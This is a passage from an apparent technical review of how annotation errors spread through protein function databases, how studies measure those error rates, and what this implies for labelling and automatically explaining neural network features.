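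GO does not accept predictions of this kind. Its staff work with CAFA, a competition for programs that predict gene function, and judge that even the newest AI entries are not yet precise enough. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Contributing GO annotations* requires curators to evaluate every large set of labels before GO includes it, whether it comes from text mining, a language model or another predictive method. The contributing group must also maintain the set. GO still accepts millions of unreviewed labels from its established programs. Experts have usually checked the rules and signatures those programs use, but nobody can check a language model by reading a list of rules.

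### How errors build up

A copied label can be wrong because the two proteins differ in function or because the original label was already wrong. Once programs search for new matches in databases that contain copied labels, the two kinds of error begin to combine.

In 2002, Gilks and colleagues developed a probabilistic theory of this process and applied it to a simple model of a database. They extended it to databases organised in levels in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005). They describe "chains of misannotation", in which each wrong label becomes the source of the next. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) reports that models of this kind show that copying can seriously degrade a database if it starts with enough errors.

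A much simpler calculation shows why. It is an illustration with invented error rates, and it is not the model of Gilks and colleagues. Suppose a share e₀ of the labels on tested proteins is wrong, and each copy has a probability c of turning a right label into a wrong one. If a wrong label never becomes right by accident, the expected share of wrong labels after n copies in a row is:

eₙ = 1 − (1 − e₀)(1 − c)ⁿ

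If 2% of labels are wrong at the start and each round of copying introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones, 6.9% are wrong after one round, about 24% after five and 41% after ten.

The same assumptions also show what happens as a database grows. Start with N₀ tested proteins and add new ones, each with a label copied from an entry chosen at random. That entry may be a copy too. If a share q of the existing labels is right, the next label is right with probability (1 − c)q. Repeating this until the database has N entries gives approximately:

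q ≈ (1 − e₀)(N₀ / N)ᶜ

When the database is a thousand times its original size, about 31% of its labels are wrong, and the average label is about seven copying steps away from an experiment. If programs had copied only from the tested proteins, 6.9% of the copied labels would be wrong, no matter how large the database became.

In real databases, c isn't constant, because copying between near-identical proteins is much safer than copying between distant relatives. Errors also cluster, because every copy of a wrong label is wrong too, so an average of 24% could mean that most families have almost no wrong labels and a few have mostly wrong ones. A program that copies only from tested proteins must leave many others unlabelled, since they have no tested relative that is similar enough.

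### Documented error chains

The clearest evidence of copying is a spelling mistake. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022) describes a study that found "Putaitve" instead of "Putative" in 99 protein records. The proteins resembled one another, so it is much more likely that programs copied the mistake than that people kept making it. Many of the early records now have the right spelling, but in 2022 the mistake was still in 83 GenBank records and 46 records in RefSeq, NCBI's reference collection. The misspelling does little harm, but a wrong function label can spread in the same way without such an obvious sign of copying.

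IMP dehydrogenase is a better-known case with more serious consequences. The enzyme carries out the step that limits how fast cells make guanine nucleotides, which they need for DNA and RNA. Most versions have a catalytic domain, which catalyzes the reaction, and two CBS domains, which also occur in other proteins. One well-studied version has no CBS domains but still works.

PIR's curators found at least 18 proteins in various genomes that had been named IMP dehydrogenase or something related, apparently because their CBS domains resembled the enzyme's. Wu and colleagues described four of them in detail, all of which lacked the enzyme's catalytic domain. Three came from *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*, a heat-loving microbe. Because of those three names, KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, had wrongly included the enzyme in the microbe's pathway. Wu and colleagues searched the whole genome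 and found no sign of a real IMP dehydrogenase.

PIR corrected all its own entries, and Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL corrected some of theirs. GenBank's protein translations and RefSeq still had the wrong names in 2002. The step from the names in *A. fulgidus* to KEGG's pathway is well documented, but the order in which the sequence databases acquired the error is less certain. Jones, Brown and Baumann, in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations* (2007), write that it spread from PIR's database to the others, citing Wu and colleagues. But Wu and colleagues don't give that order, and they attribute the names in *A. fulgidus* to the centre that sequenced its genome.

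In HAMAP, a collection of family-based rules that UniProt uses, a current rule for the enzyme lists the catalytic domain separately from the CBS domains. A curator who sees only CBS domains in a protein therefore has a clear reason to doubt that the protein is this enzyme.

A label can also spread between two proteins that share no domain, through a third protein that contains a domain from each. Wu and colleagues found such mistakes among enzymes that help make the amino acid histidine. Some of these enzymes have a domain that carries out reaction A, some have a different domain for reaction B, and some have both. If a program names a two-domain protein after reaction A alone, a protein with only the B domain will match it well and get the same name. One entry in PIR's database had the code for the wrong one of the two reactions. Wu and colleagues think this probably happened because whoever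 named the proteins had compared single domains instead of whole sequences.

There is good evidence that some proteins were wrongly labelled as mandelate racemase, but the copying of that label is inferred. Schnoes and colleagues, who audited four databases, examined a bacterial protein with this label. It did not match the statistical model of the mandelate racemase family, but it did match the model for a related enzyme, fuconate dehydratase, and had all the amino acids needed for that enzyme's reaction. Eleven other proteins in the NR collection were extremely similar to it and had the same wrong label. Schnoes and colleagues call this a likely case of error propagation. However, NR's records don't show how each protein got its label, so several laboratories could have made the same mistake independently, for example by using the same faulty reference.

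They also made a film of how similar proteins accumulated in NR between 1993 and 2005. A single protein with an early wrong label was often joined in later years by similar proteins with the same wrong label. Copying would produce this pattern, but a shared method that kept making the same mistake would produce a very similar one.

A label can also become wrong because a program drops a word. Pfam, a database of protein domains, has two domain models named after mandelate racemase and muconate lactonizing enzyme. The domains occur in many related enzymes with different functions, so a match shows only that a protein belongs to this broad group. In NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, some proteins were labelled "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" without the word "domain" or any mention of Pfam. A reader would take this to mean one enzyme that performs both reactions, but no enzyme in the group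 does. Schnoes and colleagues assume the label was originally meant to record membership of the group. They did not count these labels as errors because their audit tested only labels for specific functions.

### Tracing and limiting errors

A curator who finds a wrong label needs to know which other labels depend on it. Since 2006, GenBank has had a field for recording an annotation's source. Goudey and colleagues checked 123 million bacterial records and found that 89 million (73%) had structured information about the source of the annotation. About 9 million of those pointed to a source record that NCBI had since removed or merged with another. The number of broken links is probably higher, because many records didn't include the version of the source.

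An error may remain uncorrected even when its source is known. Only the group that submitted a record to GenBank can change its annotations. RefSeq's staff can correct their own version, but a program that searches GenBank will still find the old label. Goudey and colleagues call the result "staleness", meaning that the source record has changed but its copies have not.

Provenance can also disappear when a person approves a machine's suggestion. GO lets curators use AI tools to suggest labels from experimental papers if a trained curator reviews each one. The label then gets an experimental code, which is reasonable because the evidence is an experiment, but a later user can't tell from the code that a language model chose the term. If the model often made a particular mistake, GO would need some other record to find the labels the model had suggested.

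A stricter safeguard is to copy only labels with experimental evidence, which keeps each copy one step from an experiment. GO's ortholog rule copies only labels backed by one of five kinds of experimental evidence. It also leaves out NOT labels, since a relative may well have a function that the tested protein lacks. The Gene Ontology Consortium's *Automated transfer of experimentally-verified manual GO annotation data to mouse-human orthologs* (2023) applies the same principle to labels copied from human genes to mouse genes, and records the human gene in the With/From field. The zebrafish database ZFIN describes a manual version in *Manual transfer of experimentally-verified manual GO annotation data to orthologs* (2007), in which a curator judges whether two proteins are similar enough, copies only labels with experimental support, and names the source protein.

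Copied labels call for caution even when a curator has approved them. Jones and colleagues estimated that 49% of GO's curated labels based on sequence similarity were wrong in 2006, compared with 13% to 18% of its other curated labels. Their method relied on strong assumptions about how alike correct labels should be, so the exact figures are doubtful. They also advised against using similarity-based labels as a source for new predictions, and that advice does not depend on the exact figures.

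Many proteins have labels that experiments have confirmed only for proteins with very different sequences. Goudey and colleagues compared 10.6 million bacterial proteins that had an enzyme code with the nearest protein for which an experiment had confirmed the same code. For 19% of them, about 2 million proteins, the two sequences were less than 35% identical. These labels may still be correct, since some enzymes keep their function while much of their sequence changes. But a direct comparison with the tested protein would have given little support for copying the code. Goudey and colleagues suggest that biologists annotate these proteins again.

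Programs can also avoid some errors by copying less. If a protein clearly belongs to a large group of related enzymes but not to any one family within it, Schnoes and colleagues recommend labelling only the group. They also recommend setting the similarity threshold for copying separately for each family, because a threshold that is safe in one family may be too low in another.

Finally, a database can give machine labels an expiry date. The *Saccharomyces* Genome Database, which covers baker's yeast, adopted a one-year limit for computational predictions. After that it removed them unless the group that made them had rerun its analysis on current data. GO has a similar rule that electronic annotations should be less than a year old. Its automatic checks report older ones, and one set of reports listed thousands from some contributing databases. The rule matters most for files that outside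 groups send in, since GO's own programs run again at every release. Expiry helps only once somebody has corrected the source of a wrong label, because otherwise the next run produces the same label again.

### What would justify copying a label between features

Copying labels between proteins relies on common descent and on natural selection, which has often removed changes that would stop a protein working. Most pairs of neural network features have no such history, and many features don't reappear when the random seed changes. Researchers therefore have to test what any resemblance between two features predicts.

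How much researchers can test depends on where the two features come from. The comparison below is inferred from the gene databases and the experiments on features described earlier, and nobody has tested it as a set of rules.

| Where the two features come from | Closest case in biology | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Two dictionaries for the same layer of one model | Two attempts to predict the same gene from the same DNA | The features' directions, and their activity on the same text |
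| Different layers of one model | No close equivalent | Activity on the same text; directions only where the layers share a common stream of activity |
| A model and a copy of it that had further training | Genes with a common ancestor | The same feature in both models, including its effects on the output |
| Two models trained separately | Unrelated proteins that evolved the same function | Activity on the same text; directions only after fitting a map between the models |

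Only the copy with further training descends from the original model. It starts with all of the original's weights, so researchers can apply the original dictionary to both models and check whether a feature still responds to the same texts. Descent makes it plausible that the feature's label still holds but does not prove it, because further training may change how later layers use the feature even if it still responds to the same texts. A duplicated gene can likewise take on a new function.

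The comparison with biology counts against copying labels between two separately trained models. Unrelated proteins sometimes carry out the same reaction, but biologists discover this by testing both, because their sequences don't reveal it. Copying is also risky because changing the random seed was enough to change which representations the permutation networks learned.

High similarity between two directions is a good reason to consider copying a label from one to the other, but it isn't enough to justify the copy. The cosine of 0.7 used in the matching studies is a convention for counting matches, and it doesn't establish that two features deserve the same label. A catalogue's curators could set a separate threshold for each pair of dictionaries, following the advice of Schnoes and colleagues on protein families. They would use features whose labels had already passed tests in both dictionaries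 to find how similar two directions must be for their labels to nearly always agree.

Two features with very similar directions can still need different entries. Feature 6510, for example, is active on most words that start with S but not on "short". Suppose a new dictionary for the same layer has a feature with a very similar direction, and researchers test both features on a list of words that start with S and a list of words that don't. They might find that the new feature responds to "short" but not to "snake", because another feature in its dictionary has absorbed "snake". The general label "starts with S" would still be a fair description, but the note about "short" would be wrong. A program that copied the whole entry would therefore introduce an error, even though the original entry was accurate.

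The biggest difference from biology is that this test would take a few minutes of computing. Researchers can measure any feature on any text, so they can treat a matching feature's label as a hypothesis and rerun the original tests on the new feature. They would also need texts on which the new feature is most active, because the old test texts might not include anything that only the new feature responds to. Without a new test, a copied label would be hard to defend except as a placeholder.

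However, retesting a feature's activity is easier than retesting its other labels. Testing a label for the feature's effect on the output requires an intervention in the new model, and testing a label for its role in a circuit may require many. Curators would be most tempted to copy these labels, even though similar activity is weaker evidence for them than for other labels.

### Where feature labels are already reused

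The language model writes most automatic explanations from scratch rather than copying them, so a wrong label on one feature does not directly cause a wrong label on another. Nobody appears to have traced an error through a chain of feature labels, as Wu and colleagues did for IMP dehydrogenase.

Identical labels are also weak evidence of copying. Researchers labelled features by hand in the collection with 101 "plural nouns" labels, and plural nouns are common enough to explain the repetition. An unusual mistake shared by many labels, such as the misspelling in GenBank, would be much stronger evidence.

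Researchers sometimes make new labels from old ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' merged summaries performed weakly, which suggests that such rewriting can lose information, though each summary described a single feature and did not transfer a label from one feature to another. Published studies also reuse labels from Neuronpedia, for example to compare them with labels from a new method. A wrong label could distort the comparison, but it would not change any other feature's entry.

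Other routes are possible, though there is no documented case of an error spreading through them:

- A team that starts a new autoencoder from the features of old ones might keep the old labels. Training could change what the features respond to while the labels stayed the same.
- Developers could train a language model to write explanations by giving it existing ones as examples. Its mistakes would then resemble those of the earlier model, and as with UniProt's language-model names, nobody could trace a given mistake to one source.
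- A website might show the label of the nearest feature wherever a new feature has none. This would be best-match transfer, with no shared ancestry to support it.

An error can also affect many features without any copying, if one language model labels them all and tends to make the same mistake. The closest biological case is a faulty rule that mislabels every protein in a family. The remedy would be similar too. If a catalogue recorded which model wrote each label and the exact instructions it was given, curators could find all the labels that model had produced and generate them again.

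Experience with gene databases suggests three additions to the entry for a label copied from one feature to another. The With/From field would name the donor feature, including its dictionary and version. A second field would give the number of copies between the label and the nearest direct test, a number that GO's codes do not record. Finally, the copied label would expire when the donor's label changed, or after a fixed period, unless somebody had tested it on the new feature. No one has proposed this combination for feature catalogues. It would be much easier to introduce now than after several generations of copying, when some source records may no longer exist, as in GenBank.

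## Measuring how many gene labels are wrong

The last section's calculations used invented error rates. Actual error rates are hard to measure because nobody knows for certain what most proteins do.

The first studies compared the labels that different groups had given to the same small genome. Where two groups disagree, at least one must be wrong. This method gives only a lower limit on the error rate, because it misses cases where both groups copied the same wrong label. Schnoes and colleagues cite an error rate of at least 8% from that early work.

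### Checking labels against well-studied enzymes

Schnoes and colleagues used a *gold standard*, a set of objects whose function is known well enough to check other labels against. Theirs consisted of 37 enzyme families. Experiments had shown which amino acids each family needs for its reaction, and biologists also knew the three-dimensional structure of at least one member in 35 of the families. The families belong to six superfamilies. Members of a superfamily share an ancestor and part of their chemistry, but each family catalyzes its own reaction.

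The researchers collected 7,255 sequences that GenBank NR, TrEMBL, KEGG or Swiss-Prot had labelled with one of the 37 functions. They then tested each label in four steps:

1. Does the sequence match the statistical model of the right superfamily?
2. Does it match the model of the right family?
3. Does it have the amino acids that the reaction needs?
4. Does it match the family's model closely enough to pass a threshold set for that family?

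A label that failed any step counted as wrong. One protein labelled as galactonate dehydratase failed at the last step, where it scored 126.6 against a threshold of 843.6. Other evidence suggests it is a gluconate dehydratase, a related enzyme. Another protein failed the third step because it had a histidine where the reaction needs a lysine.

The share of wrong labels varied greatly between superfamilies, as these three show:

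| Superfamily | NR | TrEMBL | KEGG | Swiss-Prot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% | About 0% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% | About 0% |

The worst superfamily, haloacid dehalogenase, averaged more than 60% wrong labels in the three databases that rely mainly on automatic labels (NR, TrEMBL and KEGG). For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the labels were wrong in at least one database. NR, TrEMBL and KEGG have similar error rates, but these results are not independent because the databases contain many of the same sequences with the same labels.

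Swiss-Prot did far better, with almost no errors in most families, but a few families had high error rates. For example, experiments had shown that one soybean protein was a glutathione transferase, yet both NR and Swiss-Prot labelled it as a different enzyme, glyoxalase I.

About 85% of the errors in NR were *overpredictions*, labels more specific than the evidence supports. These proteins belonged to the right superfamily but matched the named family too weakly or not at all. Such a label often gets the general chemistry right but the particular reaction wrong. This error may do little harm in an overview of a genome, but it could ruin a model of the organism's metabolism.

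To check their results, Schnoes and colleagues searched the literature on 1,155 sequences whose labels they had judged wrong, and found experiments that contradicted their judgement in only six cases. Biologists had also characterised 27 of the sequences since the first analysis, and the four-step test had classified 26 of these correctly. Looser thresholds lowered the error rates somewhat, but most of the wrong labels still failed. The researchers ignored words such as "predicted" and "likely", which made the count stricter because a hedged label was treated the same as a confident one.

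When the researchers rechecked a random 111 of the 1,112 wrong labels in NR, 96% had not changed, three had been corrected, and one protein no longer had a function label. The share of newly submitted sequences with a wrong label also rose, from almost zero in 1993 to about 40% in 2005.

These percentages don't represent all proteins. The study covered only enzymes, and each superfamily in it contains several families that catalyze different reactions but have similar active sites, the parts of the enzyme where the reaction takes place. Copying the label of the best match is especially likely to produce errors in such groups, whereas many other proteins have relatives that are much easier to identify. There is no obvious way to adjust the figures for easier families, because the error rate did not correlate with a family's size or with how much its sequences varied. Within the enolase superfamily,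 NR's error rate ranged from 0% for fuconate dehydratase to 90% for mandelate racemase.

### Adding errors on purpose

Jones and colleagues wanted an error rate for GO's curated labels, for which they had no gold standard. They started from the agreement between similar proteins. For each protein, they searched for others with a similar sequence and kept the match whose GO terms agreed best. They measured the agreement as a precision:

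P = (the match's GO terms that the first protein also has) ÷ (all of the match's GO terms)

They then replaced a known share of the matches' labels with errors, from 2% to 40%, and measured how far the precision fell. For labels that did not come from sequence similarity, the results lay close to a straight line:

P = 0.758 − 0.706x

Here x is the share of labels replaced. To estimate how many labels were already wrong, the researchers extended the line backwards to the precision that error-free labels would have. Nobody can observe this maximum precision directly, but it is less than 1 because similar proteins can have different functions.

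Jones and colleagues estimated the ceiling in two ways. For the first, they assumed that any two proteins with at least one term in common would agree completely if there were no errors, which gave 0.882. For the second, they assumed that UniProt's curators make no mistakes and measured the agreement among proteins those curators had labelled, which gave 0.851. The error rates follow from the line:

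(0.882 − 0.758) ÷ 0.706 ≈ 18%

(0.851 − 0.758) ÷ 0.706 ≈ 13%

For similarity-based labels, the line started at 0.305 with a slope of −0.282, and both ceilings were about 0.44. These values gave the 49% estimate mentioned in the previous section. For all curated labels together, the estimate was 28% to 30%.

The added errors contribute less to these results than the design suggests. Replacing a tenth of the labels destroys roughly a tenth of the matches, so the slope can be almost entirely predicted in advance. The estimated error rate therefore depends mainly on the assumed ceiling, especially for similarity-based labels. If their ceiling were 0.39 instead of 0.44, their estimated error rate would be about 30%, not 49%.

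The method also counts some correct labels as errors. If two proteins share a function but a curator has recorded it for only one of them, their labels don't match. A label that is slightly more general than the other also counts as a mismatch, because the method accepts only exact matches. The estimate also changed with the similarity cut-off the researchers chose for their search.

### Testing the proteins in a laboratory

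The most direct way to check gene labels is to make the proteins and test what they do. Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) did this for one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases, in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*. They chose this class because it is medium-sized and easy to test. The enzymes use oxygen to convert acids such as lactate, releasing hydrogen peroxide, which a dye can detect.

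BRENDA, an enzyme database, listed 1,058 different sequences in this class, but only 17 had experimental support. Of those 17, 14 came from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, although more than 90% of the class was bacterial.

Rembeza and Engqvist selected 122 sequences from across the class, had the genes made, and put them into the bacterium *E. coli* to produce the proteins. The proteins had to dissolve before they could be tested, and only 65 did. The researchers tested each of these 65 on six acids.

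All previously known enzymes of the class share a domain. Of the 65 proteins tested, 24 had this domain, and 14 of those worked as oxidases. Of the 41 without it, six acted on a single acid, which is unusual for the class and suggests that they normally do something else. The rest were inactive or showed no consistent preference. Further tests on the proteins without the domain confirmed four other enzyme activities.

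Proteins without the domain made up 78% of the class, so Rembeza and Engqvist concluded that at least 78% of the labels were probably wrong. By 2019 the class had almost tripled, while the number of sequences with the domain had fallen slightly, and their estimate rose to 87%.

There is strong evidence that many of these labels are wrong, but the exact share is extrapolated from 41 tested proteins. A label can be right even if the protein lacks the expected domain, because enzyme classes group proteins by the reaction they catalyse, and unrelated proteins can evolve to catalyse the same reaction. It can also be right if the protein was inactive when tested, since the protein may have folded badly in *E. coli*. Ten of the 24 proteins with the expected domain were also inactive. The best evidence comes from the proteins that the researchers found to have a different activity, though a reaction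 seen in a test tube might not be the protein's function in a living cell.

Some of the errors may have started with an experiment. Biochemists originally mistook one of these enzymes for an oxidase, and Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that the wrong label was then copied to similar proteins. If so, a label can be unsafe to copy even when it came from an experiment.

Most of the wrong labels belonged to proteins with no clear relation to the real oxidases, a problem Schnoes and colleagues had found in only 3% of their sequences in 2009. To see whether the oxidases were unusual, Rembeza and Engqvist compared sequences across the whole of BRENDA with the nearest characterised enzyme in the same class. About 18% were less than 25% identical to that enzyme, and a similar share lacked its domains.

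That 18% is best treated as a set of suspected errors. Some of the labels may be right but flagged because, for instance, a sequence is incomplete or an experiment never reached the databases. The comparison would also miss most overpredictions, since two closely related enzymes can have very similar sequences and the same domains but catalyse different reactions.

### Letting later experiments decide

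Laboratory tests on this scale are expensive, but biologists constantly publish new experiments done for other reasons. Škunca, Altenhoff and Dessimoz (2012), in *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations*, used such experiments to judge older labels. They compared GO annotations from January 2008 with those from January 2011 for twelve well-studied organisms, including humans, mice and baker's yeast.

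An electronic label from 2008 counted as confirmed if a later experiment supported it. It counted as rejected if a later experiment led to a NOT label for the same function, or if the label had disappeared by 2011. For each GO term they calculated two measures:

reliability = confirmed ÷ (confirmed + rejected or removed)

coverage = new experimental labels that an electronic label had predicted ÷ all new experimental labels

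A label that was still there in 2011, with no new experiment for or against it, did not affect its term's reliability.

Electronic labels had an average reliability of 0.52, compared with 0.33 for labels that curators had inferred without direct experimental evidence. Much of that gap came from one group of mouse labels, which GO had removed because of doubts about the papers behind them. Without labels of that evidence type, the curators' average rose to 0.58. So the electronic labels were about as reliable as the curators' inferences, and they predicted far more of the later findings.

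A reliability of 0.52 does not mean that 48% of electronic labels were wrong. GO has few NOT labels, which makes the measure too generous, but counting every removed label as wrong makes it too harsh. HAMAP's labels, for example, scored badly partly because its curators had chosen to predict more cautiously and had withdrawn many old predictions. Biologists also tend to test functions they have reason to expect, which probably favours confirmation.

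The reliability of labels varied widely around the averages. Labels derived from enzyme codes and from UniProt's terms for locations in the cell were the most reliable, and labels from UniProt keywords were more reliable than those from InterPro. Very general terms were nearly always correct, while specific ones ranged from almost always confirmed to almost always rejected.

### Why both findings on electronic labels can hold

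Many biologists treat electronic labels as the least trustworthy kind and leave them out of their analyses. The 2009 audit seems to justify this practice and the 2012 study to contradict it, but they measured different things.

The 2009 audit by Schnoes and colleagues and the 2012 study by Škunca and colleagues differ most in what counts as an error. Suppose a program labels a protein as galactonate dehydratase and an experiment later shows that it is a gluconate dehydratase. Schnoes and colleagues would count the label as wrong. Under the rules of Škunca and colleagues, the experiment would confirm the more general term that covers both functions, and the wrong specific term would count as an error only if a curator removed it or added a NOT label. The 2012 measure can therefore miss overprediction, the most common type of error in the 2009 audit.

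Many of NR's labels came from submitting laboratories that relied on simple similarity, whereas most of GO's came from keywords, families and rules that curators had prepared. The 2012 study covered only organisms that biologists know well, and it included general terms as well as specific ones.

Škunca and colleagues compared electronic labels with curators' inferences, which may themselves be poor. If the high error rate that Jones and colleagues estimated for similarity-based labels is even roughly right, matching curators who had no experiment to rely on is only weak evidence that electronic labels are accurate.

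A blanket rule against electronic labels is therefore hard to defend, because it discards most of the available information and keeps curators' inferences that are not clearly better. But there is still good reason to doubt an electronic label for an enzyme in a diverse superfamily. Škunca and colleagues recommended giving different electronic methods separate evidence codes, so that users could make such distinctions more easily.

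### Blind contests

A program can look accurate because its developers trained it on the answers. CAFA, the Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation, prevents this by collecting predictions before the answers exist. The organisers publish a large set of protein sequences, and teams submit their predictions by a deadline. Biologists then publish new experiments, curators add the results to GO, and the organisers score the predictions only on proteins that have gained experimental labels since the deadline.

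Each prediction links a protein to a GO term, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The organisers try every confidence threshold in small steps and calculate:

precision = correct predictions ÷ all predictions above the threshold

recall = correct predictions ÷ all new experimental labels

F = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program's score is its highest F-measure across all thresholds. Before scoring, software adds the broader terms that each label implies, so a prediction that is right in general but wrong in detail gets partial credit. Specific terms can carry more weight than general ones.

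A contest can only score predictions against the annotations that biologists happen to produce. The third round therefore included laboratory screens, which gave hundreds of genes new annotations (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019, *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations*). In the fourth round, the organisers waited five years for new annotations, longer than in any other round. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) describes that round's results for 148 methods and 46,205 proteins. Predictions had improved in all three aspects of GO since the second round, though several older methods still ranked in the top ten.

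De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge*, report better accuracy in the fifth round than any method achieved in the earlier rounds. They credit predicted protein structures, the growing number of experimental labels, and language models trained on protein sequences. A sixth round opened in October 2025 with $50,000 in prizes, according to Friedberg (2025) in *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*.

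Some of the best programs in the fifth round also used the text of scientific papers. *GORetriever* describes one such component, which its developers also built into the winning entry. Adding it to an existing program raised the weighted F from 0.587 to 0.604. About 92% of the proteins in the contest had papers attached, so these programs may sometimes find a function that a paper has already reported but no curator has yet recorded. This helps curators, but it is a different task from predicting the function of an unstudied protein. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues therefore also examined performance on a strict set of unpublished annotations.

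A correct prediction can also be penalised because nobody has tested it yet. Organisers usually wait only four to six months before scoring, and experiments continue long after the scores are published. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a server that stores the prediction programs themselves and scores them again whenever a new set of GO annotations appears, roughly every eight weeks. Its first test used 7,401 proteins that gained experimental labels between September 2025 and March 2026.

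PROTEA, a program that leads the server's public ranking, has published these scores, again a weighted F:

| Program | No earlier experimental labels | Labels only in other aspects of GO | Some labels in the same aspect | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEA | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| TransFew, the previous leader | 0.428 | 0.485 | 0.230 | 0.381 |
| PROTEA, similarity search only | 0.412 | 0.394 | 0.165 | 0.324 |

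Similarity search alone achieves most of the best overall score. All three do much worse on proteins that already have some experimental labels in the same aspect. The obvious functions of these proteins are usually already recorded, so the task is to find the ones biologists have missed. The fourth and fifth rounds of CAFA also showed that better methods are needed for these proteins.

These scores help explain why GO still excludes such predictions as too imprecise. If precision and recall were equal, an F of 0.6 would mean that 40% of the predictions, after weighting, had no experimental support. Some of those would turn out to be right, but nobody can yet tell which. GO could accept only the most confident predictions, but its staff would first need evidence that a program's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy on new proteins.

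This policy is in some tension with GO's acceptance of electronic labels, whose reliability was only 0.52 in the 2012 study. That figure isn't comparable with CAFA's, because Škunca and colleagues ignored untested labels, while CAFA counts them as wrong. LAFA offers a fairer comparison, because one of its baselines treats GO's own non-experimental labels as predictions and scores them against the same later experiments used to score the programs. If a program consistently beat that baseline at similar precision, GO would have a weaker case for excluding it.

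### Checking deep-learning predictions by hand

*Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions* (de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues, 2025) examines what kinds of mistake DeepECTransformer makes, which a contest score doesn't show. DeepECTransformer is a deep-learning program that predicts enzyme codes. Its developers had used it to assign complete four-part codes to 453 *E. coli* proteins of unknown function, and had confirmed three of the predictions in the laboratory.

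The experts searched databases and published papers for evidence on every one of the 453 proteins. They first compared the predictions with what UniProt contained in August 2024:

| Result | Proteins |
|---|---|
| UniProt already had the same code | 121 |
| UniProt already had the same function, with a partial code or none | 15 |
| The prediction was less precise than the existing label | 27 |
| The prediction needed individual review | 290 |

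The predictions for the first two groups, 136 proteins in all, were correct but not new. Of the 121 predictions with matching codes, 87% were already in the version of UniProt that the developers had used to build their training data. The program may therefore only have repeated its training data for roughly 105 proteins, a possibility that CAFA's delay is meant to rule out.

The experts judged a prediction wrong if published evidence pointed to a different function, if *E. coli* was known to lack the predicted function, or if experiments had shown that another protein did the job alone. For example, if deleting gene A completely removes an enzyme activity from the cell, a program that assigns the same activity to gene B is probably wrong, however similar the two sequences are. The experts marked a prediction as uncertain when the evidence was inconclusive.

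One category of error involved *paralogs*, genes related through duplication. Other categories were wrong functions that did not involve paralogs, and repeated assignments of the same function. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues conclude that current programs mostly fail to make new predictions and commit basic logical errors that a human annotator would avoid. They recommend that programs report how uncertain each prediction is.

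The results concern one program and one bacterium, but the difficulty with related enzymes seems more general. The same paper cites work in which protein language models accurately predicted the first two parts of an enzyme code but not the last two, which specify the reaction more closely. Newer methods also did well on clearly separated groups of enzymes and poorly on similar enzymes with different functions. Schnoes and colleagues found a lot of overprediction by older methods among such enzymes.

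Expert review is limited by the published evidence. *E. coli* is one of the best-studied organisms, so the experts had an unusually large literature to consult. For a little-known microbe, many more predictions would probably have stayed uncertain.

De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues also draw attention to missing labels, which an audit of existing labels can't detect. In April 2024, KEGG listed a specific function for the bacterial protein CT_611, but UniProt did not. In another case, a database recorded a function for an enzyme in one archaeal species but not for the same enzyme in any other. An error rate is hard to interpret without a measure of coverage, because a database can lower its error rate by leaving difficult proteins unlabelled.

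### What a random sample would add

None of these studies gives an error rate for a whole database, because none tested a random sample of its labels. Škunca and colleagues point out that testing even a small subset with new experiments would be too expensive.

Researchers could practically check a random sample of labels in a feature catalogue, because they can run a network on new text in minutes. A random sample of 400 features would give the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points, with 95% confidence, however large the catalogue. Sampling each layer or labelling method separately would also show where the errors cluster. This proposal is an inference from the limits of the gene studies. It would work only if researchers had a reliable test of whether a feature's label is right, and they have no set of features as well understood as the 37 enzyme families.

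## Testing automatic explanations of network features

A label such as "references to watermelons" implies which texts should activate a feature, and a computer can measure whether they do. The usual method automates both the labelling and the check. One language model, the *explainer*, reads texts that activate the feature and writes the label. Another, the *scorer*, predicts the feature's activity on other texts using only the label. The label gets a high score if these predictions are accurate.

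### How the scores work

Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method for single neurons. GPT-4 wrote an explanation and then *simulated* the neuron, which means that it predicted the activity on every token from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between the real activity a and the simulated activity s over all tokens in the test texts:

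r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) ÷ √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of a and s. The score is 1 if the simulated activity rises and falls exactly in proportion to the real activity, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. OpenAI published explanations and scores for every neuron in GPT-2 and called the explanations imperfect.

Huang and colleagues tested some of these explanations more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on all texts about a concept and on no others. Missing some of those texts lowers a neuron's recall, and responding to other texts lowers its precision. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons gave little or no control over the concepts they supposedly represented.

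Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict the feature's activation on every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed two tests that need less compute in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), and most researchers now use these. In *detection*, the scorer reads texts and decides which ones activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the scorer reads texts with some words marked and decides whether those words fit the label. If the label is "the tight end position in American football", the scorer should accept a text with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" marked.

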